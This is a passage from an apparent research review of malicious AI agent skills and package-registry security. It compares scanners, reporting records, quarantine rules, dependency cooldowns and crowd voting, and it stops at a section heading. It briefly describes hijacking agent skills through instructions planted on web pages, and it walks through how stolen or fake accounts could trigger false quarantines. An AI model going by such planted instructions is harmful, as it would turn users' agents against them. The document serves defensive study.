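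VirusTotal detected the problem with Code Insight, a tool that uses a language model to summarise what a skill would do rather than what it claims to do. By 2 February it had analysed 314 skills from hightower6eu and found them all malicious. VirusTotal offered to add its scanning to ClawHub's publishing process, and ClawHub adopted it. Under the rules OpenClaw announced, ClawHub approves skills that VirusTotal finds harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones.

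The security company Snyk was searching the registry at the same time. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills in a collection of 3,984. That was far fewer than Koi found, but they hadn't had time to review everything their scanner flagged. Eight of the 76 were still available when they published on 5 February.

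They also report that their most serious checks detected 90–100% of the confirmed malicious skills. This range is little help in estimating how many the scanner missed, because the team found those skills by reviewing the scanner's own alerts.

A later campaign used skills.sh, a registry that lists skills stored on GitHub, instead of ClawHub. In July 2026, a malicious skill there accumulated more than 1.7 million recorded installations, though attackers can inflate such counts. The skill collected login keys and cloud passwords from developers' machines. The sites hosting it removed it within 12 hours of being notified, but copies remained in other repositories and on users' computers.

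### Why the scanners rarely agree

Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, compared the results of three scanners on 67,453 skills, the latest public versions on ClawHub on 31 May 2026. The scanners look for different things:

- VirusTotal checks the bundled files against about 70 antivirus engines and the reputation of web addresses.
- A static scanner searches text and code for patterns such as dangerous commands or exposed passwords.
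- SkillSpector, made by the chip company NVIDIA, partly relies on a language model to judge what the instructions would allow an agent to do.

More than half the skills in the registry, 35,600 in all, were flagged by at least one scanner. Of these, 82% were flagged by only one scanner and 468 skills by all three. No two scanners agreed on more than 10.4% of the skills that either had flagged.

That last figure overstates the disagreement. SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that the static scanner flagged. Even if it had flagged all of them, the overlap would have been only 13.5%, because SkillSpector flagged 49% of all skills and the static scanner flagged less than 7%.

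The disagreement between VirusTotal and the static scanner is more striking because they flagged similar numbers of skills. They agreed on 586, compared with about 343 expected by chance.

ClawHub gives the scanners' results and information about the publisher to a language model, which makes the final verdict. The model classified 25,504 skills as suspicious and 206 as malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 73% of the malicious skills and 13% of the suspicious ones, compared with 7% and 75%, respectively, for SkillSpector.

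Both patterns make sense because antivirus engines recognise malicious files, while SkillSpector looks for skills that give an agent too much freedom. A registry that relied on SkillSpector alone would have missed nearly all the skills that ClawHub classifies as malicious. No scanner had flagged 50 of the 206 skills, and the language model classified those 50 as malicious based on other evidence.

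Holzbauer and colleagues had found similar disagreement in March. The table compares how many ClawHub skills each scanner flagged in the two studies.

| Scanner | Date | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's own scanner | March 2026 | 41.9% |
| Holzbauer and colleagues' language-model classifier | March 2026 | 38.8% |
| VirusTotal | March 2026 | 36.2% |
| Cisco's Skill Scanner | March 2026 | 16.7% |
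| SkillSpector | May 2026 | 48.7% |
| VirusTotal | May 2026 | 7.7% |
| Static scanner | May 2026 | 6.6% |

The share of skills that VirusTotal flagged fell from 36% to 8% in under three months. The registry grew by about 50,000 skills in that time, but growth alone would explain the fall only if VirusTotal had flagged fewer than 2% of the new ones. A change in how VirusTotal judged skills, or in how the researchers counted its results, is more likely. Either way, a flag rate depends as much on the scanner's settings as on the skills.

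### What repository context changed

Many skills belong to a larger software project, which may show why a skill needs a risky command. Holzbauer and colleagues tested whether this context could clear up false alarms. They randomly sampled 3,000 pairs of skills and their GitHub repositories from the skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own classifier had rated as risky. They could copy 2,887 of the repositories.

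A language model then read parts of the skill, the project's introduction and up to three other files. It assessed whether the skill fitted the project and whether the project looked malicious. Only 15 pairings (0.52%) remained suspicious.

The result suggests that most of the alerts were false, but it doesn't establish what share of skills are malicious. An attacker can write a project description to match a malicious skill, and the model was given at most 100 lines of each additional file. Two researchers checked 18 of the flagged repositories by hand and considered all of them harmless. If one in ten flagged repositories had been malicious, a sample of 18 would have had a 15% chance of containing none.

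The study also excluded ClawHub's skills from this test because they have no GitHub repository attached, so the 0.52% figure can't be applied to the two-fifths of ClawHub's skills that OpenClaw's scanner flagged. For registries that do link to repositories, the check costs about one cent per skill.

Linking to repositories can also let attackers take over abandoned skills. The team found 121 skills on skills.sh and another registry, SkillsDirectory, that pointed to seven abandoned repositories. Anyone could have registered the old account names and replaced the skills, so the team reserved the names. ClawHub prevents this attack by storing its own copies.

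### How the scanners compared with human reviewers

Agreement between scanners doesn't show which of them is right. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared three of ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. Two reviewers with software security experience each examined the same 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then resolved their disagreements by discussion. They decided that 69 skills raised a definite concern and 111 did not.

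| Scanner | Sensitivity (share of problem skills flagged) | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model scanner | 61.06% | 67.40% | 18.72% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 50.74% | 15.46% |
| Static scanner | 21.67% | 74.84% | 4.62% |

The best scanner missed nearly four in ten of the skills that the reviewers had concerns about. The reviewers also found a concern in about 24% of the skills that none of the three scanners had flagged.

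The reviewers flagged anything that deserved a closer look by a person, including risks to privacy or money, so a skill from an honest but careless developer could count as a problem. These figures therefore don't measure how well the scanners detect malware. VirusTotal isn't designed to find most problems of that kind.

The sample is also narrow. To ensure that the reviewers and the scanners had seen the same files, Xiong and Zhang used only skills whose current version exactly matched an archived copy from March. Just 276 of 61,990 skills qualified, and the 180 in the sample came from that group. Frequently updated skills are probably underrepresented.

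Xiong and Zhang tested seven simple features that a registry might use to avoid some of this work, such as a skill's number of files, scripts, versions or downloads. None consistently predicted which skills would still be listed later. For instance, higher download counts were associated with disappearing in the March data but with staying in the June data. The association reversed again among skills created by 20 March.

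Whether a skill stays listed is only a rough sign of its safety, because owners remove harmless skills too. Nearly 98% of the skills listed in June were still listed in July, regardless of quality.

### Searches for confirmed malware

Two teams built scanners specifically to find malicious skills and then reviewed the results by hand. Zhao and colleagues translate a skill's instructions into a simple program, so that "read this file and upload it" becomes two explicit steps. Their scanner, SCS, connects these steps with the bundled scripts and tracks sensitive data through them. In the PowerPoint skill, it can trace the presentation from the backup step in the instructions, through the script, to the outside server.

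SCS flagged 2,473 of the 66,157 ClawHub skills in a snapshot from 20 April 2026. The researchers ran the flagged skills in a test environment, reviewed the evidence by hand and confirmed 627 as malicious, or 0.95% of the snapshot.

Two publishers account for 88% of the 627 skills, with 354 from hightower6eu and 198 from another account. Without them the count falls to 75, or about 0.1%, so the overall rate mainly reflects these two accounts.

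hightower6eu's presence in an April snapshot is odd, since VirusTotal had exposed the account in early February. Either ClawHub took more than two months to remove those skills, or the snapshot included copies that users could no longer install. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable in the registry's records. ClawHub had labelled 19 of those 23 malicious and four suspicious.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MALSKILLS*, searched more widely, collecting skills from seven registries and scanning the 150,108 that remained after removing duplicates. Their scanner, MalSkills, flagged 620, and manual review confirmed 400 as malicious. Two researchers reviewed each case independently, and a third settled disagreements. Nearly 90% of the confirmed skills stole data.

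The scanner's precision varied greatly between registries. On ClawHub the reviewers confirmed 230 of 252 flagged skills (91%), but on the other six only 170 of 368 (46%). Many of the false alarms installed software from the internet or logged in to an outside service. To decide whether such a skill was malicious, the reviewers often had to look at the program it downloaded.

Both scanners were less precise on live skills, where malware is rarer, than on prepared collections. Precision fell from 80% to 25% for SCS and from 95% to 65% for MalSkills.

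The collections also don't reliably show which scanner is better. The next table compares results from the two papers. The false positive rates for Zhao and colleagues are calculated from the accuracy and detection rates they report, averaged over five language models.

| Scanner | Detection, Zhao and colleagues | False positives, Zhao and colleagues | Detection, Wang and colleagues | False positives, Wang and colleagues |
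|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCS | 95% | 24% | Not tested | Not tested |
| MalSkills | 94% | 60% | 92% | 5% |
| Skill Scanner | 90% | 53% | 96% | 23% |
| SkillSpector | 88% | 51% | Not tested | Not tested |

MalSkills wrongly flagged 5% of harmless skills in its developers' test and 60% in their competitors' test. The choice of language model and the choice of harmless skills each explain part of the gap. Zhao and colleagues took some of their harmless skills from the most installed on ClawHub.

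### Risky capabilities and malicious purposes

ClawHub itself marked 38% of its skills as suspicious or malicious, while Zhao and colleagues confirmed about 1% as malicious. Both figures can be right. At the 1% rate, only about one in 40 flagged skills would be malicious, even if ClawHub had flagged every malicious skill.

Most of the difference comes from what "suspicious" means. A skill has a risky capability if it lets an agent do something that could cause damage, such as run commands or read passwords, and a malicious purpose if its author wants to cause that damage. Koc and colleagues explain that ClawHub uses "suspicious" for skills that users should review before trusting, including honest ones with unclear descriptions or more access than they need.

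A skill for controlling a Roku device, published by a known OpenClaw maintainer, does what it promises, but it also accepts commands through Telegram without clear access control and doesn't explain this properly. ClawHub labelled it suspicious. Another skill, which saves meeting notes by using the owner's existing login, got SkillSpector's maximum risk score of 100, but ClawHub passed it because it is open about what it does.

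*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured capability and purpose separately for 6,309 skills from the registries ClawHub and skillsmp. A language model read every file, and the researchers ran nearly all the skills in an isolated environment. Seven in ten skills had at least one risky capability, and half could run commands, but only 5.4% appeared to have a malicious purpose. About a third of the skills with any sign of a malicious purpose were hacking tools published openly, which a security tester might use legitimately.

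To see what the model had missed, the researchers read 140 randomly chosen skills that it had passed and found no malicious ones. This is reassuring, but it is still consistent with up to 2.1% of the passed skills being malicious, or about 125 of the 5,971.

The studies' rates form a rough scale from capability to confirmed harm:

| What the study counted | Share of skills |
|---|---|
| At least one risky capability (Pandey and colleagues) | 70% |
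| "Suspicious" in ClawHub's verdict (Koc and colleagues) | 37.8% |
| Malicious or suspicious purpose, as judged by a model (Pandey and colleagues) | 5.4% |
| Confirmed malicious on ClawHub (Zhao and colleagues) | 0.95% |
| "Malicious" in ClawHub's verdict (Koc and colleagues) | 0.3% |
| Confirmed malicious on seven registries (Wang and colleagues) | 0.27% |

Scanners have trouble telling malicious skills from honest ones because both use the same commands. When Wang and colleagues removed the step in which a language model considers how a skill's actions fit together, the false positive rate on their test collection rose from 5% to 49%.

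Requiring authors to declare what a skill needs would let a scanner look for anything beyond that. The current format's optional list of tools only lets the agent use those tools without asking, and doesn't forbid others. Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with a readable header declared anything, and 59% of those left out something the skill could do.

Warnings about risky capabilities are still useful, because an attacker can hijack a legitimate skill that reads web pages by planting instructions on a page, and a carelessly written skill can expose passwords. But a registry that puts the same warning on a carelessly written skill and one built to steal passwords does little to help users tell them apart.

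### Limits of the counts

Researchers define "malicious" differently. ClawHub labeled a skill malicious that openly helps agents get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated visitors. A reviewer looking only for harm to users might pass this skill, because the person who installs it isn't the victim. Model verdicts also change between scans. When Pandey and colleagues scanned 89 skills again, only 84% got the same verdict.

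Like the scans of model hubs, these searches give minimum counts that depend on the snapshot date. A study that began in the summer would miss the 604 skills that disappeared between April and July.

Later researchers may not be able to repeat this work. During Xiong and Zhang's study, the public repository of ClawHub's published skill files became inaccessible, and ClawHub stopped providing the text of user comments.

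Some of the researchers also have a stake in the results. Koc and colleagues work for the OpenClaw Foundation and for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector, and their conclusion that a registry needs several kinds of scanner suits both organizations. Snyk sells security software. Pandey and two of his co-authors work at Metano Labs, which keeps their study's scoring rules private. Koc and colleagues have published their dataset, so outsiders can recalculate how often the scanners agreed, but they can't yet check which scanner was right because the release contains no human labels.

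## Records of user reporting at PyPI, npm, Hugging Face and ClawHub

Finding a malicious package or skill protects few people until the registry learns of it and takes it down. PyPI has published figures on reporting and removal since 2023. npm, Hugging Face and ClawHub have no comparable public record, so most of the evidence on how well reporting works comes from PyPI.

### How PyPI's reports changed

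Until 2023, people reported malware to PyPI by e-mail, and each report went to all four administrators. One of them would inspect the package, remove it if it was malicious, and reply to the reporter, copying the others. The administrators could not see who was handling which report, so two of them could work on the same one while another report went unanswered.

The e-mails were also slow to read because each one was free-form text that an administrator had to interpret, and many were duplicates (di, 2022, *Malware detection and reporting infrastructure to support 3rd party reports*). In the forum thread *Malware Triage Volunteer Opportunities?*, someone offered to help sort the reports and was told that administrators reviewed every report themselves and would probably want to continue, to avoid removing harmless packages.

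In September 2023 PyPI moved e-mailed reports to a shared inbox, where administrators could assign, tag and close each one. PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report* compares the first 31 conversations in the new inbox with 59 from the last two weeks of its earlier data. The share answered within an hour rose from 68% to 80%, and the share that took more than 12 hours fell from 10% to zero. PyPI presents this as an improvement, but the samples are small, and the share answered within 15 minutes fell from 53% to 40%. The new inbox probably helped most with reports that would otherwise have been lost.

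PyPI added a report button in March 2024. It asks users for a reason and a link to the suspicious lines in Inspector, a site that displays a package's code. PyPI's software attaches each report to the project in its database, so administrators can act on it with a few clicks. They no longer have to work out which package an e-mail refers to and then find the code. PyPI also gave trusted reporters an interface for sending reports from their own programs.

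PyPI's *Safety & Security Engineer*, a review of the year from August 2023, says that administrators resolved over 90% of reports within 24 hours and spent less than a minute on more than 95% of those. Users sent reports by e-mail for several months of that year, so the reporting button can't fully explain these results.

PyPI has kept its reports since March 2024. Before that, deleting a malicious project also deleted the reports about it, which is one reason there are few earlier records.

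### Who sends the reports

By about August 2024, 76 people or organisations had reported malware through the new system. Three had sent more than 200 reports each, five had sent 10 to 99, and 68 had sent fewer than ten. Over roughly the same period, PyPI received 498 reports through the web button, 403 through the interface for trusted reporters and six from its own administrators.

If both sets of figures cover the same reports, the top three reporters sent at least two-thirds of the 907. The interface for trusted reporters received only 403, so the top three must have sent nearly 200 through the web button. The 498 web reports therefore did not all come from ordinary users.

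This concentration helps administrators, who get to know the three reporters and how reliable they are. But it also means PyPI could lose a fifth or more of its reports if one researcher changed jobs.

### Response times

| Period | Volume | Response |
|---|---|---|
| March to August 2023 | 1,303 e-mail threads | Most finished within about 8 hours |
| August 2023 to about August 2024 | About 2,000 messages | Over 90% resolved within 24 hours |
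| 2025 | More than 2,000 reports | 66% handled within 4 hours, 92% within 24, the slowest in 4 days |
| May 2025 to May 2026 | More than 2,800 reports | No figure |

The last two rows come from PyPI's review of 2025 and from Larson's slides, and their periods overlap by more than seven months. The volume of reports has not clearly grown since 2023. Both the 1,303 e-mail threads and the rate of 2,800 reports a year amount to about eight a day. This comparison is rough because the threads included some spam and support requests, and a single e-mail could report several packages.

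The response times are also hard to compare. For the 2023 figure, PyPI measured the time between the first and last messages in a thread, and the last could be a reporter's thank-you note. It left out threads of more than four messages and seven threads that lasted over two weeks. The only measure that appears twice is the share resolved within 24 hours, which hardly changed, from over 90% to 92%.

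Delays at PyPI seem to occur mainly because reports arrive at all hours, not because they take administrators long to handle. At a minute each, 2,800 reports would take about 47 hours a year, although a few difficult ones take far longer. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, PyPI still had only one full-time safety employee, Mike Fiedler, in May 2026, along with a handful of volunteer administrators. Someone who works 40 hours a week is off duty for more than three-quarters of the week. The slowest response in 2024 took just over four days because the report came in over the Fourth of July weekend.

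Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security work, pays for Fiedler's job and Larson's, which covers Python more widely. PyPI's record therefore depends on a grant as well as a few reporters.

### Why older studies found much longer times

Studies from 2020 reported that malware had survived on package registries for hundreds of days. Ohm and colleagues found an average of 209 days for malicious packages they collected from npm, PyPI and the Ruby registry RubyGems. This average and PyPI's four hours measure different things, so the gap between them is not a reliable measure of improvement.

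The older studies measured time from the upload, while PyPI measures it from the report. If a malicious package goes unnoticed for a year and an administrator removes it an hour after the first report, PyPI records one hour. A few packages that last for years can also raise an average considerably, but they have little effect on the share of reports handled within a day.

Long delays before discovery were still common a few years later. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem*, traced 861 malicious PyPI packages and found that 28% had been available for more than two months before anyone identified them. One, `pyscrapy`, had been available for five years.

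The closest match to the 2020 measure is a chart in PyPI's review of the year to August 2024, which covers the time both before and after a report. PyPI describes a fall from "months-and-days to hours-and-minutes". The chart excludes nights and weekends, when responses are slowest, and it can't include unreported malware. Even so, much of the improvement is probably real. PyPI removed 65 projects in 2019, compared with about 12,000 in 2022, most of them malware.

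### Quarantine and the automatic rule

Quarantine removes a project from the index that installers read, so pip can't find it. The owner and security researchers can still see the project's status, but the owner can't change the project while it is quarantined. PyPI had considered adapting yanking, an existing feature that lets owners withdraw a release, but installers can still fetch yanked releases. Other programs can now also read the quarantine status and warn their users, which might have helped the person who couldn't find LiteLLM 1.82.8 on its project page.

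PyPI also considered quarantining single releases but postponed this in 2024 because it thought malicious releases of established projects were rare. LiteLLM and Telnyx both had such releases 15 months later.

By the end of 2024, PyPI administrators had quarantined about 140 projects and cleared only one. The main benefit of quarantine was that administrators could act before they were certain that a project was malicious, and an automatic system could do the same.

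In 2024, PyPI proposed automatically quarantining a project if two trusted reporters, or one trusted reporter and one ordinary user, reported it. Reports from additional ordinary users would have no effect. This would prevent someone with 50 fake accounts from taking down a project, but accurate reports from 50 real users would not trigger a quarantine either. The 13 users who reported LiteLLM would have counted as one ordinary user, so they could not have triggered a quarantine without a trusted reporter.

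Alpha-Omega (2025) reported that Fiedler was working on automation early that year. After the automatic quarantine of Telnyx, PyPI promised a blog post about the system, but the newest posts on its blog in late November 2026 didn't include one. Keeping the rule secret would offer limited protection, since PyPI's software is open source and an attacker may be able to find the rule in the code.

### How someone could abuse the rule

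If the rule in force resembles the 2024 proposal, an attacker could use it against a harmless project:

1. The attacker steals the login or access key of one trusted reporter.
2. The attacker opens an ordinary PyPI account.
3. Both accounts report the same popular project as malware.
4. PyPI's software quarantines the project.
5. New installs fail, and so do installs of other packages that depend on the project, until an administrator lifts the quarantine.

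The second report adds almost no protection because anyone can open an account, so the rule's security depends on the least careful trusted reporter. Requiring two trusted reporters would force an attacker to steal two of their accounts, but it would delay the response to real malware until a second trusted reporter noticed it.

For a project like LiteLLM, which has about 1,700 installs a minute, a four-hour quarantine would cause about 400,000 installs to fail. In 2025, a third of reports took longer than four hours. Administrators would probably hear much sooner that a popular package was missing, and PyPI planned to have its software alert them to every automatic quarantine.

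The attack would disrupt the project only temporarily. Nobody would receive malicious code, and the project's files, history and name would remain intact, whereas after a deletion PyPI would have had to reconstruct some database records by hand. The attacker would also lose the stolen account once administrators looked into the false report. The attack would do the most harm just after a project had released an urgent security fix, because a quarantine would keep users from installing it.

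A patient attacker could instead earn trusted status by reporting real malware, including malware that the attacker had uploaded.

### npm and ClawHub

npm's package pages have a link for reporting malware, and staff at GitHub, which owns npm, review the reports. GitHub has no known equivalent of PyPI's yearly figures, so nobody outside the company can say how many reports npm receives or how long they wait.

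Outside databases fill a small part of this gap. OpenSourceMalware's *The Software Supply Chain Malware Landscape* (2026) describes a database of more than 166,000 threats, including malware on npm, PyPI and ClawHub. The company adds a median of 1,000 threats a week. According to the report, malware on npm and PyPI grew at similar rates between January and mid-May 2026. The database shows what researchers have found, but not how quickly the registries responded.

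ClawHub relies more directly on ordinary users. After the ClawHavoc campaign in February 2026, OpenClaw let any signed-in user report a skill. According to its documentation, a skill would be hidden automatically if more than three different users reported it. Each user could have up to 20 reports open at once. Moderators could restore a hidden skill and ban people who abused reporting.

This rule needs no trusted reporters, so it can work at any hour and on skills that no researcher has examined. But four accounts are enough to hide a competitor's skill. The people behind ClawHavoc published from 12 accounts and, with 20 reports per account, could have hidden 60 legitimate skills at the same time.

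Under PyPI's proposal, a group of users can't trigger a quarantine without help from a trusted reporter, even if they are all honest. ClawHub's rule doesn't require a trusted reporter, so a group of fake users can hide a skill. ClawHub could reduce this risk by giving more weight to users whose earlier reports were correct.

### How Hugging Face's policy developed

Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, trace Hugging Face's policy on uploads back to its May 2021 terms of service, which said little more than that the company could remove content at its sole discretion.

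The first major test came in June 2022 and involved hateful text, not malware. Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher and YouTuber, trained a language model on more than 130 million posts from a section of the forum 4chan known for hateful posts, and uploaded it as GPT-4chan. A graduate student prompted the model with four harmless tweets. One of its replies to the first was a racial slur, and it responded to the third with a conspiracy theory about Jews.

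After three days, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the model on its public discussion page but offered to keep it online if Kilcher added warnings and turned off the features that made it easy to use. Staff later blocked access completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool".

The discussion page worked reasonably well for GPT-4chan, because anyone could try the model and see what was wrong with it. It is less suitable for an infostealer or a backdoor, because most users won't notice one and a public report also warns the uploader.

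Until June 2023, users who reported a malicious model to Hugging Face had no specific rule to cite. The company's August 2022 content policy set rules for comments and discussions but only invited public feedback on models and datasets. In June 2023 the company replaced that policy with a single list of content restricted across the site, including malware, phishing and code designed to gain unauthorised access to computers.

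Hugging Face also started a public list of takedown requests from governments and companies, which had ten entries by November 2023. The list doesn't cover malware reports from users, and the company has no known figures for those. In the case reports, Hugging Face removed the nullifAI models within a day of the report, but `test-lora-weights` was still online about four months after Ali reported it. By comparison, PyPI's slowest case in 2025 took four days.

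The takedown list shows another way to misuse reports. In August 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice. Staff cited a ban on political uses in the licence of the software it was based on. Hugging Face at first concealed part of the removal request, and later said the request had come from the rights holder. Gorwa and Veale say it is unclear whether official pressure was behind the request. They also note that GitHub apparently refused to remove similar projects worldwide after requests from the Chinese authorities.

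A licence complaint can therefore lead to the removal of a model that breaks no rule about harmful content. When the full request is published, as on GitHub, outsiders can judge whether the complaint was genuine.

| Library | Who can report | Automatic effect of reports | Public figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | Logged-in users, trusted reporters | Quarantine, exact rule unpublished | Number of reports and response times |
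| npm | Users, through a form | None known | None known |
| Hugging Face | Users, through a public discussion | None known | Takedown requests from governments and companies only |
| ClawHub | Signed-in users | More than three reports hide a skill (February 2026) | None known |

### Waiting before installing

Even a fast registry takes an hour or two to respond to a report. Users can wait out that period with a dependency cooldown, which makes the installer pick the newest release that has reached a minimum age.

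The installer uv has such a setting, as does pip from version 26.1, but users have to switch it on. PyPI recommends setting it once for the whole machine so that it applies to every install.

According to Slashdot's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Hope to Boost Supply Chain Security*, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for keeping a project's dependencies up to date, now waits by default until a release is at least three days old before proposing the update. The delay therefore applies to many developers who would never have changed a setting. But it affects only Dependabot's own proposals, so it doesn't protect someone who runs pip by hand.

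The malicious LiteLLM releases stayed on PyPI for about 2.6 hours in March 2026. A cooldown on new releases of either three hours or three days would have protected everyone who used it.

Uploads on Hugging Face tend to stay up longer. Users who waited three days before accepting any change to a model would have avoided Mir2k's altered templates for most or all of the time they were online. The fake Qwen2 model stayed up for about five days, so a three-day wait would not have protected people who found it near the end. The settings in pip and uv don't apply to models.

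Waiting also delays security fixes, and attackers often exploit a weakness soon after it becomes public. Dependabot and Renovate, a similar tool, therefore exempt security updates by default. Dependabot relies on GitHub's database of known weaknesses rather than on the publisher's description, so attackers shouldn't be able to avoid the wait by labeling malicious releases as security updates, as one Slashdot reader suggested they would.

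### Whether anyone would notice if everyone waited

Another Slashdot reader objected that a cooldown only postpones the problem, because if everybody waits three days to run a new release, the first victims will discover the attack on the fourth day instead of the first.

The March attack on LiteLLM supports this objection. McMahon found the malware because he had installed it and it disrupted his computer. If he had been using a cooldown, someone else would have had to find it.

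Most people who report malware search for it rather than waiting to become victims. Chainguard's *Hunting malware on package repositories* describes researchers who run their own detection systems on PyPI and report what they find. They download new releases to examine them, so a cooldown that delays installation on other people's machines doesn't affect their work. The few reporters who send most of PyPI's reports almost certainly work this way, since hardly anyone would come across 200 malicious packages by accident. In October, security companies reportedly detected the malicious LiteLLM release within six minutes.

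A cooldown also helps when detection is no faster. Nearly half of the LiteLLM downloads in March came after the first report, while PyPI was still handling it, and users with a cooldown would have avoided those downloads too.

The objection is strongest for malware that looks harmless until it runs on a real victim's machine. A release might contact an outside server that sends nothing suspicious for the first week, or check for signs of a test environment. If scanners and researchers miss it, a cooldown only postpones the attack. But some people will always install early, because they haven't changed the default or need a new feature, and they may notice what the scanners missed. The cooldown then protects careful users partly because others were exposed first.

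### Copies that survive removal

When PyPI removes a package, copies can remain on mirrors, which many companies and universities run to give their users faster downloads. Guo and colleagues searched 14 mirrors for 2,035 malicious packages.

| Mirror | Malicious packages found | Share of the 2,035 |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | 1,661 | 82% |
| Beijing Foreign Studies University | 1,638 | 80% |
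| Tencent | 1,362 | 67% |
| Douban | 369 | 18% |
| Kakao | 224 | 11% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 5 | 0.2% |

When a mirror keeps packages that PyPI has removed, the cause is often technical. Some mirroring software, including the widely used Bandersnatch, may add new packages without deleting the removed ones. Alibaba's result shows that a mirror doesn't have to keep them.

The highest shares are probably too high, because Guo and colleagues searched the mirrors of Tsinghua, Tencent, Alibaba and Douban for copies of packages that had already disappeared from PyPI. Packages missing from PyPI and all four mirrors were less likely to enter the collection, which raises the share that the mirrors appear to have kept.

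The study's best-known figure is that 622 of the 861 malicious packages with download records (72%) were downloaded for longer after their discovery than before it. A package discovered after one day and last downloaded three days later would count. The study's summary says that over 72% of malicious packages remained for an extended period after discovery, which readers could mistake for the share still on mirrors. The download records came from Google Cloud rather than the mirrors, so the figure doesn't measure how long mirrors keep malware.

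Model hubs have the same problem, even though they have no formal mirrors. After Hugging Face disabled the timdedid models, a copy of one remained on Ollama. Another user may have uploaded it without knowing what it contained.

The copies on users' own machines are the hardest to reach, because a registry usually can't tell who installed a package. Developers can check their projects with OSV-Scanner, a free tool that compares a project's dependencies with a public list of known malicious packages. OpenSSF, the foundation that released the model-signing tool, demonstrates the scanner on a project that uses LiteLLM, and it reports the malicious version. But the scanner examines only the versions a project lists now. A developer who installed LiteLLM 1.82.8 in March and upgraded the next morning would get no warning, even though the attackers might already have stolen their passwords.

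## Whether votes, ratings and popularity reveal a threat

A user report gives a reason that an administrator can check. A single report to PyPI is enough if the lines of code it identifies steal passwords. Votes, ratings, likes and downloads come without reasons, so a library can only add them up, and the total is useful only if enough of the people counted knew what they were judging.

The difference between investigating reports and counting votes matters most when harm is hard to notice. Suppose 1,000 people use a malicious model and each has an independent 1% chance of noticing. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%, so a library that investigates every report will probably learn about the model. But only about ten people will notice, so a vote would still favor the model by 990 to ten. If those ten gave it one star and the others gave it an average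 of 4.4, its rating would fall only to 4.37.

### Votes on phishing sites

PhishTank is a public list of phishing sites, which imitate banks and other companies to steal passwords. Anyone can register, submit a suspicious web address and vote on other people's submissions. PhishTank publishes a verdict once an address has enough votes. Users can't see the count until they have voted, which makes them less likely to copy each other.

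Moore and Clayton, in *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites*, analysed 200,908 addresses submitted to PhishTank between February and September 2007. The 3,798 participants cast 881,511 votes, an average of 232 each, but most voted only a few times. A curve fitted to the data implies that, of every 100 people who cast at least 30 votes, about 23 cast more than 300 and five cast more than 3,000. PhishTank's 25 moderators cast 74% of all votes, and two anti-phishing organisations submitted more than 60% of the addresses. Most of PyPI's malware reports also came from a few people.

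Newcomers made far more mistakes. Voters rejected 44% of addresses from people who submitted only one, 17% from those who submitted 11 to 100, and 1.2% from the most active submitters. These figures partly measure how well newcomers agreed with regulars, because the regulars cast most of the votes.

As far as Moore and Clayton could tell, most of PhishTank's verdicts were right. They found 42 that PhishTank later reversed, including one that had labelled eBay's main site as phishing. Twelve of the 42 had been unanimous. Moore and Clayton probably missed other reversals, because PhishTank kept no public record of them and the two only began looking partway through the study.

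The researchers also found that 161 people who mostly voted on disputed addresses had chosen the same addresses about 90 times as often as chance would predict. They thought these people were more likely to be making the same honest mistakes than conspiring. Some overlap was to be expected, because the researchers selected these people for voting on disputed addresses, which made up only about 3% of all addresses.

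PhishTank's main weakness was speed. For four weeks, Moore and Clayton compared it with a company whose employees checked suspicious sites. Without duplicates, the company's list of ordinary phishing sites was only slightly longer, with 8,730 addresses against PhishTank's 8,296. For addresses on both lists, PhishTank received the submission about 11 minutes earlier than the company on average but confirmed it about 16 hours later. The malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 were on PyPI for only two and a half hours, so a vote that slow would have come too late to protect anyone.

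Duplicates also wasted much of the voters' time. One criminal gang put a different web address in each e-mail, although many led to the same site. PhishTank treated each address as a new case, and people voted 550,851 times on 3,260 of the gang's domains.

### How attackers could rig a vote

An attacker could vote to clear their own phishing site, or try to discredit PhishTank by getting legitimate sites listed. Moore and Clayton considered several simple defences and found problems with all of them.

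| Defence | Problem |
|---|---|
| Limit the number of votes per account | It restricts the most active honest users, and attackers can open more accounts |
| Count votes only from people who have often been right | 97% of submissions were phishing, so anyone could build a good record by always voting "phishing" |
| Ignore people who have made many mistakes | The most active submitter also had the most rejected submissions, 578 |
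| Ignore people who are wrong more than 5% of the time | For submissions, this would exclude 44% of submitters, and attackers can improve their record with easy votes |

They suggested that PhishTank could rely only on its moderators if it suspected an attack. This would be safer but would replace the public vote with a review by 25 people.

They also concluded that the right answer should be hard to guess. This would be a serious problem for votes on models, because the two ModelShield scans found real malware in about one in 82,000 Hugging Face models. At that rate, an account that voted "safe" on every model without looking would be right more than 99.99% of the time. A hub would learn more from a user's record of confirmed malware reports.

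### Why Web of Trust did better

Web of Trust let people rate whole websites through a browser plug-in. According to VentureBeat, users scored a site's trustworthiness, reliability, privacy and child safety, and the results appeared as coloured icons beside links in search engines.

Chia and Knapskog (2012), in *Re-evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Web Security*, found that Web of Trust, a service based on users' ratings of websites, identified bad domains more comprehensively than three automated services. A few active users dominated participation, as on PhishTank, so a crowd can still find things that software misses even when most of its members contribute little.

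Several design choices set Web of Trust apart from PhishTank. Users rated a site on several qualities instead of deciding whether one address was phishing. They often raised scams, illegal pharmacies and misuse of personal information, which the automated services didn't assess, so some of the crowd's advantage probably came from covering more kinds of harm, not from being better at detecting malware. Web of Trust had also taken measures against manipulation. Chia and Knapskog found that many users based their input on facts that others could verify, which makes that input more like a report than a simple vote.

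### Well-rated extensions that spied on users

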